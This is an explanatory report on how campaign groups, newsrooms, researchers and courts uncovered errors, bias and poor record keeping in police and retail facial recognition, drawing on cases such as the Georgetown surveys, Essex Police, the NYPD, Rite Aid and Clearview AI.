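# How outside groups find failures in deployed AI: facial recognition investigations and their lessons for advanced AI

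## How facial recognition fails, and who is in a position to notice

Facial recognition is software that compares pictures of faces and estimates how alike they are. Police forces use it to identify a stranger in a photograph or pick out wanted people in a crowd, and some shops use it to spot customers they have banned. In 2024, British police scanned 4.6 million faces with cameras across England and Wales and ran 252,798 searches of stored photographs, according to a 2026 briefing by POST, a research office of the UK Parliament.

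Facial recognition software makes mistakes, and some people have been jailed because they resembled somebody else. Much of what the public knows about these mistakes came from outside groups: campaign groups, newsrooms, university teams and law offices with no official power over the deployer. The deployer is the organisation that uses the system, such as a police force, shop or government agency, and the vendor is the company that makes the software. A regulator is a public body with legal powers to inspect, issue orders or impose fines. People who want to check chatbots or AI agents from outside now face some of the same obstacles as these groups.

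### From a face to a match

Facial recognition software finds a face in an image and converts its features into a list of numbers called a template. It then compares that template with others in a database and computes a similarity score for each pair. Each product has its own scale, and a score of 0.64 does not mean a 64% chance that the two pictures show the same person. A score means little until somebody has tested how often pictures of two different people score that high.

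Somebody also has to set the threshold, which is the lowest score the system will count. POST notes that some British police forces set it at 0.6, on a scale from 0 to 1, for their live cameras.

A search can also run with no threshold. The software then ranks the whole gallery of stored faces and returns the closest few, however poor the resemblance. *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2021), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which tests commercial products, labels a search "investigation" if its threshold is zero and "identification" if its threshold is above zero. An investigation search always returns somebody, even if the person in the picture has never been in the gallery, so the reviewer has to do all the filtering. Under the New York City Police Department's *Facial Recognition* (2026) policy, the software also produces a pool of candidates, and trained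 investigators compare each one with the picture by hand.

Police run these comparisons in three settings. In retrospective facial recognition, an operator searches a picture of an unknown person from CCTV or a phone (the probe image) against stored photographs after the event. British forces do this about 25,000 times a month on the Police National Database, which holds some 19 million custody photographs, according to the government's *Summary* (2025) of a laboratory test. A trained operator and then an investigating officer check the faces that the search returns. The result counts as intelligence, so police are supposed to find other evidence for it before they act.

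Live facial recognition compares every passing face with a watchlist. If it finds a match, an officer nearby decides whether to stop the person. According to the UK government's factsheet *Police use of facial recognition* (2025), the system immediately deletes the face data if there is no match, and police destroy the watchlist after each operation. In an officer-initiated search, an officer uses a phone app to photograph someone who cannot or will not give a name.

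These settings differ in how easily an outsider can notice an error. Live cameras stand in the street with signs beside them, so anyone can go and watch. Someone whom an officer photographs at least knows it happened. Retrospective searches take place out of public view, as Computer Weekly reports in *Scottish police hold almost no data on facial recognition use*, and the people whose faces come up may never hear of it. The deletion rule for live cameras protects the privacy of passers-by, but it also means that nobody can rerun the day's faces later to look for wanted people the cameras missed.

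### Two ways to count a wrong match

The false alert share is the fraction of alerts that point to the wrong person. If cameras raise 20 alerts and 5 are wrong, the share is 25%.

The false positive identification rate is the fraction of searches for people who are not in the gallery that still return a match. A live camera system searches its gallery, the watchlist, for each passing face. If 10,000 people who are not on the watchlist walk by and the system flags 5 of them, the rate is 0.05%.

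London's Metropolitan Police had 2,077 live facial recognition alerts in 2024–25, of which ten, or about 0.5%, were false, by the figures in POST's briefing. POST also gives a false positive rate of 0.0003%, which implies dividing the same ten errors by more than three million faces. Both figures are correct, but an officer who has just received an alert needs the first, and a passer-by wondering about the odds of a mistaken stop needs the second. Essex Police (2026) say of their own test results that no single figure can explain accuracy. The long dispute over whether live systems are "98% inaccurate" is largely about which total to divide by.

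The two measures differ most when wanted people are rare. The government's factsheet reports a laboratory test at police settings, in which the system had an 89% chance of spotting someone on the watchlist and, at worst, a 1 in 6,000 chance of a false alert with a list of 10,000 pictures. At those rates, if 60,000 people walked past and 10 of them were on the list, the system would find about 9 of the 10 and wrongly flag about 10 others, so more than half of its alerts would be false. The government adds that real deployments have done far better than this worst case, and the Metropolitan Police's figures are consistent with that.

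Two pictures of one person usually score higher than pictures of two strangers, but the ranges overlap. A blurred photograph of the right man can score below a sharp photograph of someone who looks like him. Lowering the threshold for a match lets in both, so police get more leads and more wrong ones. Raising it removes wrong matches but also misses right ones. Vendors describe this trade-off in their manuals, including Innovatrics' *Accuracy*.

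A small change in the match threshold can greatly change the rate of false matches. NIST published figures for a product from the vendor 3DiVi, which uses its own threshold scale. On custody photographs of white men, a threshold of 3.358 gave a false positive identification rate of 3 in 10,000, while 2.987, about 11% lower, gave a rate of 3 in 10. The Metropolitan Police's software looked less sensitive to the threshold in a 2023 test by the National Physical Laboratory, Britain's measurement institute. The laboratory got no false positives at 0.64 or above, even with a watchlist of 178,000 pictures, and eight at settings from 0.60 to 0.62, according to Biometric Update's *UK MPs examine Met Police use of facial recognition*. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, warned MPs against generalising from the test, calling such tests "a snapshot of a single version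 of a single system".

An average error rate can also hide differences between groups. NIST found in 2019 that false positive rates differed between demographic groups by factors of 10 to more than 100, as the Scottish Biometrics Commissioner's *Joint Assurance Review of the use of retrospective facial search technologies* (2025) recounts. With good-quality pictures, West African, East African and East Asian faces produced the most false positives and Eastern European faces the fewest. A threshold strict enough for one group may be far too loose for another, and a deployer who looks only at the overall false positive rate will not find out.

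### Who can see what

Nobody involved sees the whole of a failure.

| Who | Can see | Usually cannot see |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor | How the software works, its own test results, what later versions fixed | What police or shops do with a match |
| Deployer | Probe images, watchlists, thresholds, alerts, and what followed if staff write it down | The software's inner workings, wanted people it missed |
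| Person flagged | The stop or arrest, and where they really were | The score, the other candidates, often the search itself |
| Regulator | Whatever it asks for in an audit or inspection | Problems nobody mentions, records nobody kept |
| Outside group | Street deployments, published logs, replies to records requests, people's own accounts | Unpublished evaluations, searches inside police offices |

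The person flagged often has the best evidence about their own case. In April 2025, New York police used facial recognition to look for a man who was 5 feet 6 inches tall. Trevis Williams, who is 6 feet 2, then spent two days in custody, according to The Chief's *NYPD facial recognition practices face new scrutiny in watchdog report*. His lawyers had evidence that he was nowhere near the scene. But a single defendant can't tell whether the same thing has happened to anyone else.

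Customers may not act on what vendors know about their products. The Police National Database was still running version 5.5 of Cognitec's software when version 5.9 was current. A Cognitec manager said the upgrades in between had significantly reduced bias, according to Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*.

Regulators have the strongest legal powers, but they depend a good deal on what people tell them. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data protection regulator, is in regular contact with the Home Office, the interior ministry. Yet in the ICO's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), Emily Keaney, a deputy commissioner, complained that nobody had told the ICO about bias in the national database's software. The government calls oversight of police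 facial recognition "fragmented", and its factsheet lists five public bodies, besides the courts, that have a role in it. In November 2026, the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) promised a new independent body to oversee police use.

Outside groups face a different obstacle, which is getting the information they need to check police claims. After a pilot of fixed cameras in Croydon, south London, the Metropolitan Police announced that the system had scanned almost half a million people and made "just one false alert". The campaign group Statewatch asked for more under freedom of information law, and the force replied that its annual report would cover the project. Statewatch's *England police use of facial recognition technology growing rapidly* treats the figure as unverified because the force had not released the full evaluation. The claim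 may well be true, but outsiders had no way to check it.

### Failures nobody recorded, and failures somebody kept quiet

Failures can go unnoticed because nobody records them, and Police Scotland is the clearest example. It ran 4,006 retrospective face searches in 2023–24, and the Scottish Biometrics Commissioner, who oversees police use of biometric data there, could trace 81 positive matches or leads. The force kept no figures on how many matches led to an arrest, how many were right, or how often the software returned the wrong person. It audited other uses of the national database but not face searches. Staff told the reviewers that the tool was useful, and they may be right, but they had no data to show it. Police Scotland had also received no complaints about the searches, but this is weak evidence that they went well, since people can't complain about a search they don't know about.

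Missed matches are harder still to notice. A software fault shrank a large share of Scottish custody photographs from 2019 to 2024 so much that the national database could not search them. A search for someone in those photographs finds no match, just as it would for someone police had never arrested.

Police in England and Wales made 291,341 retrospective searches in the year to March 2026, and 74% returned at least one possible match, according to an account of the police inspectorate's findings in CaraComp's *Facial recognition technology* (2026), a vendor's news page. Scotland's 2% is probably not comparable, because it seems to count leads that a person accepted rather than faces that the software offered. Inspectors also found that police did not always log their searches. Infosecurity Magazine's *ICO Urges Police to Improve Data Governance in Facial Recognition Rollouts* reported that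 the ICO had already asked forces for clearer records and better accuracy checks, and had found compliance weaker for retrospective searches than for live cameras. In New York, a city inspector found gaps in record keeping in November 2026. The Legal Aid Society, which represents defendants who cannot pay, says it has seen seven wrongful arrests involving the technology in five years. That number is a minimum, because it covers only the Society's own cases.

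Human review can hide errors as well as catch them. If an officer sees that an alert is wrong and lets the person walk on, no harm follows and there may be nothing to write up. A force that counts only mistaken stops will then report fewer errors than its software made. *Live facial recognition deployment in November 2025* (2026), a UK government log of cameras at the port of Holyhead, records incorrect alerts and incorrect interventions in separate columns. It also lists the threshold, the watchlist size and the number of faces seen.

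A withheld failure is one that somebody knew about and did not disclose. Police chiefs learned in September 2024 that the national database's software was biased, more than a year before the public did, as Liberty Investigates' *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* revealed. Deployers sometimes act on the problems they find. Essex Police, for example, paused their live cameras over possible accuracy and bias risks before the ICO's audit, according to the ICO's *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026). It is less clear whether a failure counts as withheld when a deployer suspects a problem but prefers not to measure it.

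Investigators need different methods for failures that police withhold and failures that police never noticed. When police withhold a failure, records of it exist, and investigators have to obtain them. If police missed the failure, the force will answer a request for documents by saying only that it holds no such information. That answer is worth publishing, but someone still has to gather the missing evidence.

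Outside groups have six main ways to get evidence. A public records request, made under freedom of information law, can make a public body hand over logs, policies and contracts it already holds. Testing the software on photographs of known people measures how often it errs, even if the deployer has never checked. Observers at a live deployment can count stops and compare their count with the official one. People the software wrongly flagged can describe what happened and make a subject access request, a legal demand for the data an organisation holds about them. Internal documents, often from a leak or an insider, can show what a deployer knew and when. Courts can order a police force or a company to produce evidence it has refused to give anyone else.

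## Requesting records from police and other public bodies

A public records request is usually the cheapest way to begin. Anyone can send one without a lawyer or an inside contact, though they may need one if the police force refuses. Freedom of information laws apply only to public bodies, not to shops or software companies, but police files often contain what a vendor told the police.

### Writing the request

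Researchers at Georgetown University's law school surveyed 106 American police and state agencies for *The Perpetual Line-Up* (Garvie, Bedoya and Frankle, 2016). They printed their request letter along with the results, giving other outside groups a model to copy.

The letter asked for specific documents instead of posing general questions, because records laws generally give people a right to records an agency already holds and don't require the agency to explain itself or do new research. The Georgetown team requested contracts, invoices, vendors' manuals, training materials, audits, misuse reports, and policies on searches and the sources of probe images. It also asked for any agreements to share systems with other agencies, along with the number of searches each side had requested.

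Contracts show whether a vendor accepts liability for its claims. FaceFirst advertised 95% accuracy, but its contracts with the San Diego Association of Governments, a regional body with a shared police system, disclaimed liability for missing that figure. Manuals show what staff see on the screen. In one manual that Garvie and colleagues reproduced, the operator had to choose a category for a face before the software built a 3D model of it. The choices were Asian, Caucasian, Middle Eastern and generic, with none for Black people.

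An agency may refuse a long list of requests by saying that the search would take too much work. The Georgetown letter admitted that its list was long and offered a phone call to narrow it. It also cited the state's legal deadline and asked the agency to waive its fees, or at least to warn if they would exceed $50. Britain's Freedom of Information Act 2000 normally gives a public body 20 working days to reply. A police force can refuse if it would need more than about 18 hours to find the material, so a request for one named document or one year of figures often works better.

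### Asking 106 agencies the same question

The Georgetown team requested records from agencies that had appeared in news stories or press releases about facial recognition, and from the 50 largest police forces in the country. The team received more than 15,000 pages.

| Reply | Agencies |
|---|---|
| Had facial recognition or access to it | 44 |
| Used or acquired it earlier, then stopped | 8 |
| Planned to use it | 1 |
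| Sent no records and said they did not use it | 24 |
| Sent no records and did not say either way | 13 |
| Refused the whole request | 1 |
| Never replied | 15 |

The team counted 90 substantive responses, including 37 from agencies that sent no records. About half of the 106 agencies had used or acquired facial recognition. That share isn't representative of American police in general, because the team sought out known users.

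Sending every agency the same letter made them easy to compare. Of the 52 that had used or acquired facial recognition, only four had a public policy on its use, and 24 supplied no policy. Nine said they logged searches and audited them for misuse, but only one, the Michigan State Police, sent records showing that the audits happened.

Agencies also don't always follow their written policies. The sheriff's office in Pinellas County, Florida, ran a system that many other agencies used, and under its written procedure all mobile searches were "logged and subject to audit". Palm Beach County, one of the users, told the researchers that Pinellas did the auditing. But the Pinellas sheriff told them in an interview, "We don't police our users." Without the interview, the researchers might have wrongly concluded that both counties' searches were audited.

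A reply that no records exist can be a finding if the request named the document precisely. Albuquerque's police gave a clear answer to the question about audits: "Does not exist". Los Angeles police said they had "no records responsive" to the request, although their own news releases and annual reports had described at least three facial recognition projects over ten years. The researchers still listed Los Angeles as a user.

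An agency's silence is harder to interpret. If an agency neither sent audit records nor refused to send them, Garvie and colleagues assumed that it did no audits. That is a sensible default, but a records clerk who searched carelessly and missed the records would produce the same response. The team reduced the risk of error by sending each agency a draft of its profile before publication and inviting corrections.

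The survey had some political effect. Maryland had run its system since 2011 without auditing it, and the findings made the front page of the Baltimore Sun. A state legislator then proposed a bill to regulate the technology, according to *The Perpetual Line-Up*, Georgetown Law's web page about the project. The Washington Post later used records requests in its own search for wrongful arrests.

### One document from Essex

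British public bodies must by law consider how their policies affect people of different races, sexes, ages and so on. A police force usually records this in an equality impact assessment, so it is a useful document to request. In 2025, the civil liberties group Big Brother Watch used a freedom of information request to get Essex Police's assessment for its live facial recognition cameras.

Experts called Essex Police's assessment of its live facial recognition software "incoherent", according to Computer Weekly's *Essex Police halts live facial recognition over bias and accuracy risks*. Essex had bought the software from the Israeli company Corsight, but the assessment relied entirely on tests of different algorithms that other forces used. It also repeated Corsight's claim to have more or less the least biased product available. NIST, the American testing institute that had supposedly produced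 the evidence, held no information to support that claim or the accuracy figures that Corsight cited. Checking with NIST required no special access, and Essex could have done it before buying the software.

Essex have since published a revised *Equality impact assessment* (Jennings, 2026), written by the detective superintendent who authorises the deployments. It now includes figures from a NIST test in July 2022. The software wrongly matched two different people in 0.05% of comparisons for white women and 0.11% for Black women, with white and Black men in between. Jennings subtracts the lowest rate from the highest and reports a "bias differential" of 0.0006, or 6 in 10,000, the smallest of any algorithm in the test. But the rate for Black women was more than double the rate for white women. NIST also set its threshold to compare vendors, while Essex use their own threshold on the street.

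The dates in the assessment also show that Essex used the cameras on the public for about six months before anyone independent checked them for bias. Essex began using them in August 2024, and Cambridge University ran the first independent test of the force's own system in February 2025. Big Brother Watch (2026) went too far in saying that Essex had deployed a system "they had not even tested", because the force had run its own two-day trial in July 2024 with officers of different ages, sexes and ethnicities.

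Essex stopped using the cameras after 26 August 2025, about three months after the criticism appeared. The force told Computer Weekly that it paused their use because one of two studies it had commissioned found potential bias. Jennings also links the pause to three false alerts within nine days that August. Neither account mentions the campaigners, and the Cambridge test came before their criticism, so the request can't have prompted the test. But the request put the weakness of the force's evidence on the public record about ten months before the ICO's audit revealed the pause. The force has since revised its procedures and says it is confident enough to start using the cameras again.

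### Whom officers scan in South Wales

Records requests can also reveal a police force's unpublished statistics. Big Brother Watch obtained South Wales Police's figures for officer-initiated searches in 2025, in which a phone app compared people's faces with custody photographs and other databases. The Guardian reported the figures on 15 November 2026. This account is based on Bot Mutiny's *South Wales Police Face Scans Selected Ethnic Minority People at 24%* (2026), a summary of the Guardian's story.

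Officers scanned 257 adults and 14 children, including two under ten. Ethnic minority people made up 24% of those scanned, compared with about 7% of the area's residents and 11% of people arrested there.

About 65 of the 271 people scanned (24%) were from ethnic minorities. That number would have been about 19 if the scans had matched the resident population, and about 30 if they had matched arrests. Chance alone would rarely move the count by more than about ten, unless many of the scans came from the same few incidents, so the gap is probably real despite the small numbers.

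The Guardian described ethnic minority people as four times more likely than white people to face a scan. That figure comes from dividing each group's share of scans by its share of residents. Ethnic minority people accounted for 24% of scans and 7% of residents, a ratio of about 3.4. Everyone else accounted for 76% of scans and 93% of residents, a ratio of about 0.8, and 3.4 is roughly four times 0.8. The same calculation using arrests instead of residents gives a lower figure of about 2.6.

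The comparison with residents shows which communities are scanned more, but it can't show that officers chose people unfairly, because the people police meet are not a random sample of residents. Many will be younger than average, for example, and some will be visitors to Cardiff or Swansea.

Arrests better reflect the people police deal with, but police also decide whom to arrest. If officers already arrest ethnic minority people too readily, the 11% includes that bias, and the comparison will understate the problem. Arrests are also a poor benchmark for scans unrelated to crime. More than half of the scans involved someone suspected of a crime, on the run or in breach of bail, but about one in ten was for a suspected missing person, and about once a fortnight officers used the app to identify someone who had died.

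A better comparison group would be everyone whom officers stopped and could not identify another way. People who speak little English or carry no documents may be harder to identify, which could explain part of the gap without any prejudice by officers. If the gap remained among people officers could not otherwise identify, the case for unfair selection would be much stronger.

Where the app found a match, 48% of cases led to an arrest and a third to no further action. Outside groups could also make a follow-up request for these outcomes by ethnicity. If scans of ethnic minority people led to an arrest much less often, officers may have been scanning them on weaker grounds. Match rates alone would be less reliable evidence of this, because they also depend on whose pictures are in the custody database.

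Officers choose whom to photograph before the software runs, so none of these figures measures the software's accuracy. South Wales Police accepted that the numbers raise "concerns about disproportionality" and said they were reviewing their approach. They also pointed out that they make relatively few of these searches. London may soon produce more data. According to Big Brother Watch (2026), the Metropolitan Police were testing handheld facial recognition with 100 officers in November 2026.

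### Appealing and suing

Freedom of information laws let public bodies withhold certain kinds of material. The New York City Police Department (NYPD) was the only agency that refused the whole Georgetown request in 2016. It cited a state exemption for "non-routine techniques and procedures" of investigation. Georgetown appealed within the department and later sued. The law school's student legal clinic handled the lawsuit and recovered thousands of pages.

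Clare Garvie used those pages in a second report, *Garbage In, Garbage Out*, which Georgetown released in May 2019. It opens with a theft of beer from a New York shop in 2017. The camera image was too poor to produce a useful match, but a detective thought the suspect looked like the actor Woody Harrelson. Detectives searched with a photograph of Harrelson instead and picked someone from the results. Police eventually arrested that person for petty theft, according to Georgetown Law's *Clare Garvie (L'15) of the Center on Privacy & Technology*. Garvie learned of the case from a detective's presentation, and department slides showed that searching with a lookalike's photograph was a recognised technique.

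The slides also showed how detectives altered probe images. They replaced a suspect's open mouth with a closed one from a picture of a model, and pasted in open eyes found through Google. If half of a face was missing, they could mirror the other half. They had also merged photographs of two different people. The software can't distinguish the suspect's features from the added ones, so a high similarity score may partly reflect a stranger's mouth or eyes.

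At least half a dozen police departments elsewhere allowed officers to search with an artist's sketch or a computer-generated face. When researchers tried this in 2013 with a commercial algorithm and a gallery of 10,000 photographs, the right person appeared among the top 200 results in only about 1 search in 20. A human reviewer can't do much to catch the mistakes, because they have only the sketch to compare with the results.

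The NYPD did not separately count arrests that began with an edited picture, so the files do not include that number. An internal tally covering October 2011 to April 2017 listed 3,817 possible matches, 2,878 arrests and five misidentifications. Misidentifications were about 0.1% of possible matches, but the tally could not include any that nobody had discovered.

A later lawsuit gave more reason to doubt that number. In September 2020, Amnesty International asked the NYPD for records on its surveillance of that year's Black Lives Matter protests. The request covered the purchase, cost and use of facial recognition as well as drones and devices that track phones, according to Biometric Update's *Rebuffed by NYPD, Amnesty sues to learn biometric surveillance details*. The NYPD refused in January 2021. Amnesty appealed in late February, and the department rejected the appeal 12 days later,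 by the dates in *Amnesty International USA -against- New York City Police Department* from the Surveillance Technology Oversight Project (S.T.O.P.). S.T.O.P., a New York privacy group, and the law firm Quinn Emanuel sued on Amnesty's behalf that July.

The NYPD argued that the request would be a burden because it involved so many documents. In 2022, a judge found that Amnesty had "utterly refuted" this argument and ordered the department to release the records, according to the Bronx Times article *NYPD must hand over 2,700 surveillance docs on 2020 BLM protests*.

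The two groups published their early findings in November 2025, more than five years after the request. According to Amnesty International's *USA* (2025), the NYPD stopped tracking the accuracy of facial recognition in 2015 because it had found the error rate too high. This appears to conflict with an official count of five misidentifications that runs to 2017. The error rate and the count may have measured different things, such as how often the software offered a wrong face and how often investigators accepted one.

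The records also included the reasons for some searches. On New Year's Eve in 2019, police ran facial recognition on two men in Times Square after a member of the public complained that they "were not dancing like everyone else" and that one had shouted into his phone in a Middle Eastern language. Measuring the software's error rate would not reveal a search like this, because the software could have identified both men correctly.

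Amnesty International and S.T.O.P. campaign for a ban on police facial recognition, and they chose which cases to publicise. Their examples show that such searches happened, but not how common they were. A detective had estimated that about 8,000 NYPD cases would involve a face search in 2018 alone. The records were also old by the time the public heard about them, and the department could say its practices had changed.

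Winning in court does not always end the delay. S.T.O.P. filed 13 more requests with the NYPD in 2023 and 2024, some about its dealings with Clearview AI, which sells searches of photographs gathered from the internet. By October 2026, the department faced a possible contempt ruling, a finding that it had disobeyed a court's orders, for failing to hand over records. *The Fight to Release 125,000 NYPD Surveillance Records* (Pinto, 2026) describes years of denials, appeals and litigation. A small newsroom or campaign group without free legal help may have to give up much earlier.

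Requesters also have to know which agencies to ask, since even a thorough survey of police forces can miss searches by other public bodies. New York's fire department used Clearview AI to identify someone at a protest, and public defenders found out only from documents they obtained in his criminal case, which was dismissed. The Legal Aid Society (2025) then sued the fire department for withholding its records on the technology.

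## Investigating private companies that public records laws do not reach

Public records laws don't cover shops or software vendors, so outside groups investigating them have to rely on what the companies show the public and on people who have dealt with them.

| Where to look | What it can reveal | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Shops | Cameras, signs and which branches have them | A camera on the ceiling may be switched off |
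| Privacy policies | Whether the company collects face data, and its stated reason | The same wording may cover a small trial or the whole chain |
| Current and former staff | How alerts work and what managers knew | Each person has seen only a few shops, and some have grievances |
| Customers | What happened after a match | They seldom know whether software was involved |
| Subject access requests | The data a company holds on one person | Many places have no such right, and the company may have deleted the data |
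| Public bodies that buy from the vendor | Contracts, emails and sales material | No help with vendors that sell only to private firms |

Investigators usually need several of these at once. In 2026, the San Francisco broadcaster KQED described a visit to a Grocery Outlet supermarket by a man who had helped write the city's 2019 ban on its own agencies using facial recognition. He counted three cameras near the entrance and dozens more over the aisles and checkouts. He couldn't tell from the count whether any of them recognised faces, but there was a notice about facial matching on the door, and the company's privacy policy stated that the software was for identifying suspected shoplifters. If a company puts up no notice, investigators usually need information from an insider.

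### Reuters visits 75 drugstores

Jeffrey Dastin, a technology reporter at Reuters, wanted to examine a private company's use of facial recognition and heard that Rite Aid, an American drugstore chain, had a programme. *How Reuters investigated Rite Aid's use of facial recognition* (Roush, 2020) quotes Dastin as saying that early sources described one vendor's links to China and problems with another vendor's system. Reuters published its findings in July 2020, and they are reprinted in *Rite Aid put facial recognition systems in hundreds of US stores* (Awesome Capital, 2020). The team interviewed more than 40 people and read thousands of pages of internal documents from Rite Aid and its suppliers. One source read a planning document aloud to a reporter.

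Rite Aid confirmed that it used facial recognition but would not say which shops had it. Reuters (2020) found out by sending journalists to all 75 Rite Aid shops in Manhattan and central Los Angeles between October 2019 and July 2020. The cameras were easy to recognise. Most were about six inches long and hung from poles near the entrance or in the cosmetics aisle, and they carried either a model number or the initials of the vendor, DeepCam. The journalists found them in 33 shops. Rite Aid had said that signs told customers about the technology, but the journalists could find no sign in more than a third of those shops.

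Reuters then used census data to compare the neighbourhoods. In poorer areas, 17 of 25 shops had the cameras, compared with 10 of 40 in richer areas. The other ten shops were in areas Reuters could not classify. Rite Aid said it had chosen shops based on their theft records, crime data and the state of the buildings. If poorer areas had more theft, that could explain the whole pattern.

Reuters could test this explanation against a 2016 spreadsheet in which Rite Aid had given 20 of its higher-earning Manhattan shops the same rating for risk of loss. Eight of the ten shops in non-white areas had the cameras, compared with two of the ten in areas where white people were the largest group. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that wide about 2% of the time. The comparison weakens Rite Aid's explanation but doesn't rule it out, because the rating was broad and was four years old by the time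 of the visits.

Ten current and former security agents told Reuters that Rite Aid's first system, from the vendor FaceFirst, regularly misidentified people. FaceFirst's chief executive replied that its software was highly accurate and that the company knew of no complaints. The ten agents' accounts are good evidence that mistakes were common, but none of the agents could supply an error rate. Another agent showed a reporter past alerts, and some were plainly wrong, including one that matched a Black man with someone Asian. Reuters could not find out whether staff had confronted anyone over those alerts.

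One customer's case shows how hard that link is to prove. Tristan Jackson-Stankunas said a manager in Los Angeles ordered him out of a shop in September 2016 over a picture of another Black man, who he said looked nothing like him. He complained to a state agency within a week, so his account did not depend on a four-year-old memory. According to a security agent and a customer's photograph on a review site, the shop had a FaceFirst camera by then. But Reuters could not confirm that the software had flagged him, because the manager could have made the mistake without it.

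### What Rite Aid's own data added

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main American consumer protection regulator, can demand records that no reporter could. It sued Rite Aid in December 2023 under a general law against unfair business practices, which doesn't mention facial recognition. The complaint (FTC, 2023) draws heavily on the company's alert data and internal messages. Rite Aid settled without a trial, so no court has tested the allegations about facial recognition. The company said in its announcement that it "fundamentally" disagreed with them.

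Rite Aid's staff recorded thousands of false matches between December 2019 and July 2020, according to the FTC. They also recorded no outcome for about two thirds of all alerts, so nobody could calculate the share of false alerts from their reports. The FTC instead looked for errors using the alerts' locations. More than 5,000 alerts came from shops over 100 miles from the one that had added the picture to the watchlist. Some of those may have been correct, because shoplifters can travel. But more than 2,000 alerts came so close in time to an alert for the same picture in a distant city that one person could not plausibly have triggered both. At least one alert in each such pair was almost certainly false, whether or not an employee noticed. This check needs only the times and places of alerts, but it misses false matches near the shop that added the picture.

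A few pictures on Rite Aid's watchlist set off a disproportionate number of alerts. One set off more than 900 in five days, in over 130 stores. Staff in the Bronx added another in May 2020, and by July it had set off more than 1,000 alerts, nearly 5% of all Rite Aid's alerts in that period. Over 99% of that picture's alerts were in or near Los Angeles, on the other side of the country. Staff recorded outcomes for fewer than 3% of them and marked every one of those a bad match, but the company kept the picture on its watchlist.

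Rite Aid had rules for watchlist pictures, including uniform lighting, no glasses and both ears equally visible, but staff often used blurry stills from security cameras or photos taken on their phones. The company trained its security staff to "push for as many enrollments as possible", and the watchlist grew to at least tens of thousands of people. Rite Aid generally kept people's pictures indefinitely.

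Staff were supposed to check each match before acting on it. They could compare the two pictures, but the alerts generally left out the similarity score. They were also supposed to call out the suspect's name before asking anyone to leave, although most entries on the watchlist had no name. Reuters had been unable to establish whether wrong alerts led to confrontations, but the company's files showed that they did. In one case, staff called the police and asked a Black woman to leave before realising that the picture on the watchlist showed, in their words, "a white lady with blonde hair". In another, they stopped and searched an 11-year-old girl.

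The FTC alleges that Rite Aid did not test the software's accuracy before buying it or during the first trial in its shops. The first vendor's contract disclaimed all responsibility for misidentification, much like FaceFirst's contracts in San Diego. An internal presentation in favour of expansion listed a single risk: "media attention and customer acceptance".

The FTC's figures on neighbourhoods cover the whole country and are consistent with the Reuters count. About 80% of Rite Aid's shops were in areas where white people were the largest group, but about 60% of the shops with facial recognition were in areas where they were not. Alerts in mainly Black or Asian areas were also more likely to have low similarity scores, and low-scoring alerts were more often wrong. In its press release, the FTC said the software was more likely to produce false matches in those areas. That is a reasonable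 inference, but the complaint gives no false match rates by area.

Under the settlement, Rite Aid may not use facial recognition for surveillance for five years. It had to delete the pictures it had collected and any algorithms built from them. If it ever uses a similar system, it must tell people when it adds them to a watchlist or acts against them because of a match. A judge entered the order in February 2024 (FTC, *In the Matter of Rite Aid Corporation*). By then the cameras had been off for more than three years and the company was in bankruptcy, so the order matters mostly as a warning to other retailers.

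### Reaching Clearview AI through its customers

Few people outside law enforcement had heard of Clearview AI before 2020. The company had copied billions of photographs from websites and had no shops for investigators to visit, but it sold mainly to police forces, which had to answer records requests. Freddy Martinez, a researcher studying police use of facial recognition, obtained documents about the company from Atlanta's police and passed them to Kashmir Hill, then a reporter at the New York Times.

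Hill asked several police officers to run her photograph through Clearview's app. Company representatives soon phoned the officers to ask whether they were talking to the media, which showed that Clearview could monitor whom the police searched for. Her article appeared in January 2020. Clearview said that more than 600 law enforcement agencies had started using the app in the previous year.

BuzzFeed News later obtained leaked data on who had used Clearview, and in April 2021 it named 1,803 public agencies whose employees had used or tried the software by February 2020. Many had taken free trials, and some police chiefs learned from reporters that their officers had signed up. A public records request for a contract would have found nothing at those forces, and their records staff could have said so in good faith. The leaked data couldn't show what came of each search or whether the matches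 were right.

In Europe, anyone can also ask a company directly for the data it holds on them. Under data protection law, an organisation normally has a month to answer a subject access request, and it can't usually charge a fee. Matthias Marx, a computer scientist in Hamburg, sent Clearview a photograph of himself in early 2020 and received search results that contained his face. With this proof that the company held data on him, he complained to the city's data protection regulator. The regulator told Clearview to delete the template of his face, but the instruction covered only him.

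A subject access request therefore works best as evidence for a wider complaint. Campaign groups including Privacy International and noyb filed complaints against Clearview in five European countries in May 2021, and the Italian, Greek and French regulators each fined the company €20 million the following year. The fines are hard to collect because Clearview has no office in the European Union and disputes that EU law applies to it. Another drawback of access requests is that people must usually send a face search company a photo of themselves to find out whether it already has their picture.

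Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008 requires private companies to get written consent before collecting someone's faceprint, and it lets people sue over violations themselves rather than wait for a regulator. The American Civil Liberties Union sued Clearview under the act in May 2020. In a settlement two years later, the company agreed to stop giving most private businesses in the United States access to its database. Most American states have no comparable law that individuals can enforce, so the lawsuit worked only because some of the people whose photographs Clearview had copied lived in Illinois.

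### Twenty-five Australian retailers

Australia's privacy regulator ruled against Clearview in 2021. It decided that photographs of faces and the templates made from them are both sensitive information, and that creating a template counts as collecting such information. The consumer group CHOICE relied on that ruling the next year, when it investigated facial recognition in ordinary shops.

CHOICE's complaint, *Kmart, Bunnings and The Good Guys' use of facial recognition technology* (2022), describes a simple method. In April 2022, the group read the privacy policies of 25 leading retailers and asked them whether they used facial recognition. Bunnings, a hardware chain, confirmed that it did. The general retailer Kmart and the appliance chain The Good Guys did not reply, but both mentioned facial recognition in their policies. CHOICE staff then visited some of the shops and found small signs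 at the entrances of Kmart and Bunnings, including one at Kmart that mentioned "24 hour CCTV coverage, which includes facial recognition technology".

So the retailers had disclosed the practice, but in places where few customers would look. CHOICE argued that the notices had failed, citing its survey of 1,034 households, in which 76% did not know that retailers used the technology and only 8% thought that Bunnings did. The survey is good evidence of what the public knew, but weaker evidence that the signs failed. The Good Guys, for example, was trialling the technology in only two shops, so almost nobody in a national sample would have walked past its notice.

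Investigators can also use a company's privacy policy to rebut its later excuses. After the story broke, Bunnings argued that it did not "collect" customers' data because it did not keep the data. CHOICE replied that Bunnings' own policy listed "images from facial recognition software" among the information it might collect.

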